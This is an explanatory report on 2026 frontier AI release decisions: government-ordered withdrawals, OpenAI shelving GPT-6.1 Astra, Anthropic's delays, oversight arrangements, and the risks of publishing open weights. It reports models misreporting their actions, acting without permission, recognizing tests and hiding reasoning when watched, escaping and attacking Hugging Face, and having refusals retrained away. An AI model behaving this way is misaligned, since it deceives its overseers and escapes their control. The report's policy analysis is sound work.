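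The first major withdrawal of a frontier model was a response to a government order. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for federal agencies to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Later that month, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the administration barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline.

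The Associated Press reported that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them, and said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

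Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass that Amazon's researchers had used to make Fable 5 find software flaws. Critics answered that it couldn't be fixed without making the model worse at programming. To repair a flaw, a model has to find it, and anyone who sees the repair can work out what was wrong. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. According to O'Brien, Stamos said almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the action had a factual basis.

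The government's position can also be defended. Weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's demonstration, but the same bypass might have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic also showed that it could block that particular route when it later trained a classifier against the technique.

But the classifier raised false alarms during ordinary programming, and Anthropic later let Fable 5.1 search for flaws again. Both facts mostly support the critics. A developer can block one way of phrasing a request, and can treat a working attack differently from a repair, but it can't stop a model from recognizing flaws in code and still keep it good at fixing them.

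Restoring Mythos 5, the more powerful model, first makes sense if the concern was who would use it, since only selected defenders got access. The process is harder to defend. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, without a law or oversight. Without a published standard, Anthropic could not know in advance what would satisfy the government, and outsiders could not tell whether the government treated competitors alike. Fable 5 was available again by mid-July, when FAR.AI tested it.

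### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

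OpenAI therefore withheld the model because of how it behaved with ordinary users, not because its misuse safeguards had failed. A safety case about misuse wouldn't have caught either problem. The decision also shows why it helps to compare a model with its predecessor. Nobody knows exactly how much deception is acceptable in a model that can act on a user's computer, but a company can refuse to release one that is worse than the model it already sells.

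That predecessor also made the decision easier. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business. It is encouraging if a company regards cancelling an unsafe product as normal, but the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor had just overtaken it.

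### Anthropic's two delays in November

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays, which some reports treated as one. The first moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted this and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

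In the second delay, Anthropic paused the general release of some new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were, in Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage but applies the six weeks to the release. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* applies the six weeks to training and gives no fixed period for the release pause, which lasts until the systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

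The release pause is the clearer example of a decision based on a safeguard test, because Anthropic identified the classifiers as the safeguard that fell short. But it did not publish the standard or the results, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the classifiers fell or what improvement would end the pause.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, similarly complains that outsiders never saw the original training schedule and won't see the delayed training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. It also notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went on sale on November 9, shortly before the company's stock market debut. But the post also contains evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic told prospective investors in an October filing that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

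### Who should decide

Company officers know the most about a model and can restrict it within hours. They are also responsible for revenue, and the rules they have written for themselves let them take competition into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delays show that Anthropic may still choose to wait, though it is no longer committed to doing so.

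OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The argument for such clauses is that a careful company's pause may do little except let a less careful one take the lead. But every company can make that argument at the same time, and companies are under the most pressure to release when competition is close.

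Rodriguez also objects that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers could not tell whether it was safe. The testers were unsure because Astra recognized tests and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Those doubts concern the model's own behaviour more than its defences against misuse, but the example still shows how little power testers have when they can only advise.

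Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has given such access to METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson. They can see things that testers given only the finished model cannot, such as a warning that managers ignored or a deadline that keeps changing. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Embedded evaluators could also answer much of the Tech Trenches complaint by confirming when Anthropic had planned to start training and what it was waiting for.

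Outside evaluators can't make a company delay a release, and so far they get access only by invitation. The company can also restrict what they examine, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only one week of the Hugging Face incident. There are also few such evaluators. *ModelTalk*, from the podcast ChinaTalk, notes that the industry depends on METR for trusted judgments and that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has only $10 million available. If one small organization checks every major developer, its mistakes affect them all, and losing access to one company could threaten its work.

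Governments can bind every company to the same decision, which removes the fear of falling behind. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed that qualified third parties test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, with protection against political favouritism. In November he extended the proposal to training and use inside companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would create an emergency shutdown power. Mowshowitz worries in *AI #179 Part 2* that because the bill leaves enforcement to one Commerce Department official, it could go unenforced if that official is reluctant or absent, while still permanently overriding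 state rules.

The June restrictions are a good reason to worry about government control, but mainly about control without published criteria. A workable division of authority would let a company's safety officers stop a model immediately, give embedded evaluators a right to report disagreements to a regulator, and let the regulator overrule the company under written standards, with a quick appeal. None of the three should be able to approve a risky release alone. Stopping a release should require fewer people than approving one, because a mistaken delay is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release.

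People also disagree about when the decision should be made. An opinion piece, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), argues for treating models like new drugs, with strict checks before release but no slowdown in development. Those checks would address misuse by customers, but the models that attacked Hugging Face and the companies in Anthropic's disclosures did so during testing. After another escape in September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before training a new model. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the safety case has to rest on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the run. Mowshowitz doubts that this would be enough, but thinks it would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

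### When to relax protection and when to withdraw a model

A developer that wants to relax a safeguard should first test whether the relaxed version still meets the original claim, using new attacks and at least the original budget. It should then recalculate the expected harm, assuming that a universal jailbreak appears the day after the change and that repairing it takes as long as the slowest recent repair. The developer should keep the safeguard if the risk would exceed the limit before the repair was ready.

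Evidence for relaxing a restriction has to address the reason for it. For example, a year without known misuse doesn't resolve doubts left by inconclusive biology tests. Someone who gains nothing from the release should review the decision. The developer should relax the restriction for a small share of users first and be ready to restore the old settings.

Withdrawal need not mean taking a whole model offline. The response can match what has gone wrong:

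| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak works on a few dangerous requests | Repair the safeguard and search stored conversations for earlier use. |
| Testers reproduce a universal jailbreak within the attacker's budget | Block the affected subject, or send it to a weaker model, until new attacks fail. |
| A universal jailbreak is circulating and the repair will take longer than an attack would | Withdraw the dangerous functions from ordinary customers, or the whole model if they can't be separated. |
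| New tests show more dangerous ability than the safeguards were built for | Return the model to a small group of verified users. |
| Monitoring has stopped working, or the model acts outside its permissions | Stop the affected use until staff understand the cause. |

For each response, the developer should name the person who can order it and rehearse it to measure how long it takes. The developer should also tell customers before release what they would lose under each response, and offer an older model for essential work. Otherwise, a hospital that depends on the model to investigate an intrusion could lose it during the attack, and fear of harming customers this way could make the developer hesitate to withdraw the model when it should.

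## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Selling access to a model and publishing its weights are separate decisions, because a developer can reverse only the first. The developer can repair a hosted model's safeguards, limit who uses the model or take it offline. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks protect only the copy on its own servers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that a licence forbidding misuse is hard to enforce, citing allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite the licence's ban.

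Once a model's weights are published, one person can train away its refusals and share the altered copy, as people have done with many earlier open-weight models, so most attackers don't need to know how to retrain it. Novices can get published weights from the first day, whereas a thief might keep stolen weights secret.

A published model can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to retrain it and build better tools around it. The developer can then do little more than warn people, so it needs a wider safety margin before publishing than before selling access.

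### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Testing the published version is a poor way to measure the risk if attackers will use an altered one. The developer should specify how much money, skill and data an attacker would have, then retrain a copy as that attacker would and measure its dangerous abilities. It should compare the results with those of models people can already download, and with a fixed level of ability that it considers too dangerous to publish.

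OpenAI ran such a test before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI used its best training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cyber, and trained away nearly all its refusals without reducing its general ability.

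| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of retraining | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or no gain |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of four main tests and worse on three; about level on SecureBio's tests | Worse than o3, though both failed every simulated network attack unless testers gave hints |
| Compared with open-weight models | About level or slightly ahead on three main tests, clearly ahead on one | Not compared |

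OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level in both biology and cybersecurity, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a small risk. They did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which errs on the side of caution. But they could also have missed some dangers, because they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and their cyber training included no real zero-days.

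The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably expose an intruder on a live network. But someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make them unnoticed, and the developer couldn't cut off that person's access to the model once its weights were public.

The study's comparisons are more out of date than its method. In 2025, o3 was among the strongest closed models, and every model the team had evaluated was below High in cyber. OpenAI has since rated one model High in cyber as a precaution and another Critical. Newer open-weight models have also overtaken the three in the study (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). A developer publishing a model today has to repeat the comparison with current models, and can't cite the gpt-oss result as evidence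 that open-weight models in general are safe.

### Small additions and a rising total

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what available models already allow. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents little harm and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. For a similar reason, the EU's Code of Practice exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is already public.

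The weakness of this argument is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than *d* points above the best open-weight model, which now scores *A*. After *n* releases that use the full allowance, the best model scores

*A* + *nd*.

If the dangerous level is 30 points above *A* and *d* is 3, the tenth release reaches it without anyone breaking the rule. Five companies each publishing two models a year would reach it in one year.

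Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A developer can do so by setting a risk ceiling that stays fixed when rivals publish. If a rival publishes a model above the ceiling anyway, the marginal argument regains some force, but a second dangerous model can still add risk by being cheaper to run, easier to retrain or more accurate.

The result also depends on which models count as available. The Chinese company Moonshot AI said in October 2026 that it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If that frontier includes restricted models such as Mythos, Moonshot could publish a model as capable as Mythos and still meet its aim. A fair comparison would count only models that the expected attackers can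 already use without safeguards.

### How many months restriction buys

If open-weight models will soon match a model, restricting it only delays access to its capabilities. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

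GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks. On a simulated company network that required a 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier, so its lag there was longer than the headline range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

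With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic then tested the model on ExploitBench's browser flaws. It built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On that test, restricting Mythos Preview had given defenders less than five months before the weights of a comparable model were public. By October, defenders had apparently fixed only a small fraction of the flaws that Mythos models had found.

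One test doesn't show that the two models are equal overall, and the closed models have since improved. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, but ahead of GLM-5.2.

AISI's estimate covers only cyber capabilities. A delay of a few months would help less in biology, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer than a software fix.

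### Chinese developers begin to hold back

Until 2026, leading Chinese developers generally published the weights of their best models soon after finishing the models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for such a delay, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

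Z.ai also warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. It said its tests with Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, of which 53 were public when it announced the model, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The warnings gave maintainers two weeks to start on repairs, far less than the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows. Once the weights were public, attackers could use the same model to look for flaws that nobody had fixed. Z.ai promised to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, but it can enforce that limit only on its own servers.

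Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and promised to release the weights by November 4. The company had removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. But K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so publishing its weights would increase the cyber capability available to attackers despite these measures.

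The removal may also be incomplete. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, and the government testers found that K3 helped with attacks. If Moonshot filtered only the later training data, K3.1 Pro may still contain much of what K3 had learned, and an attacker could restore the missing skill more easily than in a model filtered from the start.

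Tencent released Hy4 on November 4 and said it would publish the weights and a safety report later. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses.

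Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson. They connect the companies' restraint to a government proposal to ban exports of offensive cyber technology. Alibaba could also have had a commercial reason, because customers who can't download its best model have to pay for access.

Outsiders have checked few of the developers' claims:

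| Model | Developer's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but behind it at turning them into attacks | Anthropic found strong attack skills and was able to weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities. |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Less offensive skill than an unfiltered version | None at launch; government testers had examined the earlier Kimi K3. |
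| Hy4 | No sign of higher cyber risk, and no meaningful help with harmful biology experiments | None at launch; Tencent relied on internal tests. |

Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous. But Z.ai itself advertised large gains in attack skill, so the two companies agree on the main point. The evidence that these models have dangerous skills is therefore better than the evidence that developers have reduced them. Publishing the weights lets anyone run the missing tests, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

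### What the draft export rules would change

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that China's proposed export ban covers technology for generating malicious code and evading detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could be used against certain targets. The weights of the most advanced general models would instead need an export licence. These are models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models in the global top ten for certain capabilities.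 Officials would have to decide whether the ban or the licence requirement applies to a general model that can also write attack code.

The draft may do little to stop companies from publishing weights. It exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source releases. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, describes these licences as "immediate approval upon filing". ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. As of October 20, only four Chinese models exceeded the parameter threshold, and none was thought to exceed the computing threshold.

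ChinaTalk also sees the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. A model could qualify for the top ten on usage or training efficiency, neither of which measures danger. The public consultation closed in mid-November. In the meantime, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies.

### The case for openness and the case against

Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hospitals and law firms can also run open-weight models on their own machines, without sending confidential data to a developer. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source maintainers should not depend on a few closed-model companies for defensive tools.

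Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally and how well its safeguards resist retraining. Some of AISI's safety research depends on them. Open weights also protect users from sudden changes, since a developer or government can't withdraw a downloaded copy, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 after the US order in June. But this protection covers only models that people already have. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how China's draft export controls leave Indian businesses uncertain about future releases.

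Attackers benefit from the same features. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. This shows misuse, but not how much less the hackers could have done with other tools. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Organizations that take weeks to patch known flaws are exposed to anyone who can do the same.

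The disagreement over cyber capabilities is largely about whether defenders can use a public model faster than attackers can. Defenders probably can if they control their own software and have staff to fix it, but a small clinic with old equipment often can't. In biology, filtering out dangerous knowledge takes little away from most users, so the case for publishing a general model with that knowledge intact is much weaker than the case for publishing a filtered one.

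### Choices between open and closed

Özcan and colleagues propose making models more open in steps, as developers demonstrate that they are safe. For example, a developer can host the model first and publish the weights later. This lets the developer see how people misuse the model and gives maintainers time to fix the software flaws the model finds. The developer should tie publication to a result, such as repairing the most serious of those flaws, because a fixed date may come before the repairs are finished. Waiting helps little if defenders have no prospect of reducing the danger.

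A developer can also publish a smaller or filtered model and keep the strongest one on its servers. This preserves many of the benefits for research and private use. But Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level, and the attack by the smaller GLM-5.3 supports their concern. Each published version therefore needs its own worst-case retraining test, which should measure how well any filtering resists an attacker with a given budget.

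Giving the weights only to vetted institutions helps researchers who need to alter or inspect a model, but it also creates more places from which the weights can leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. The institutions would need security as strong as the developer's. If researchers can do the same work through a restricted interface on the developer's servers, the developer can instead give them that access, which it can later revoke.
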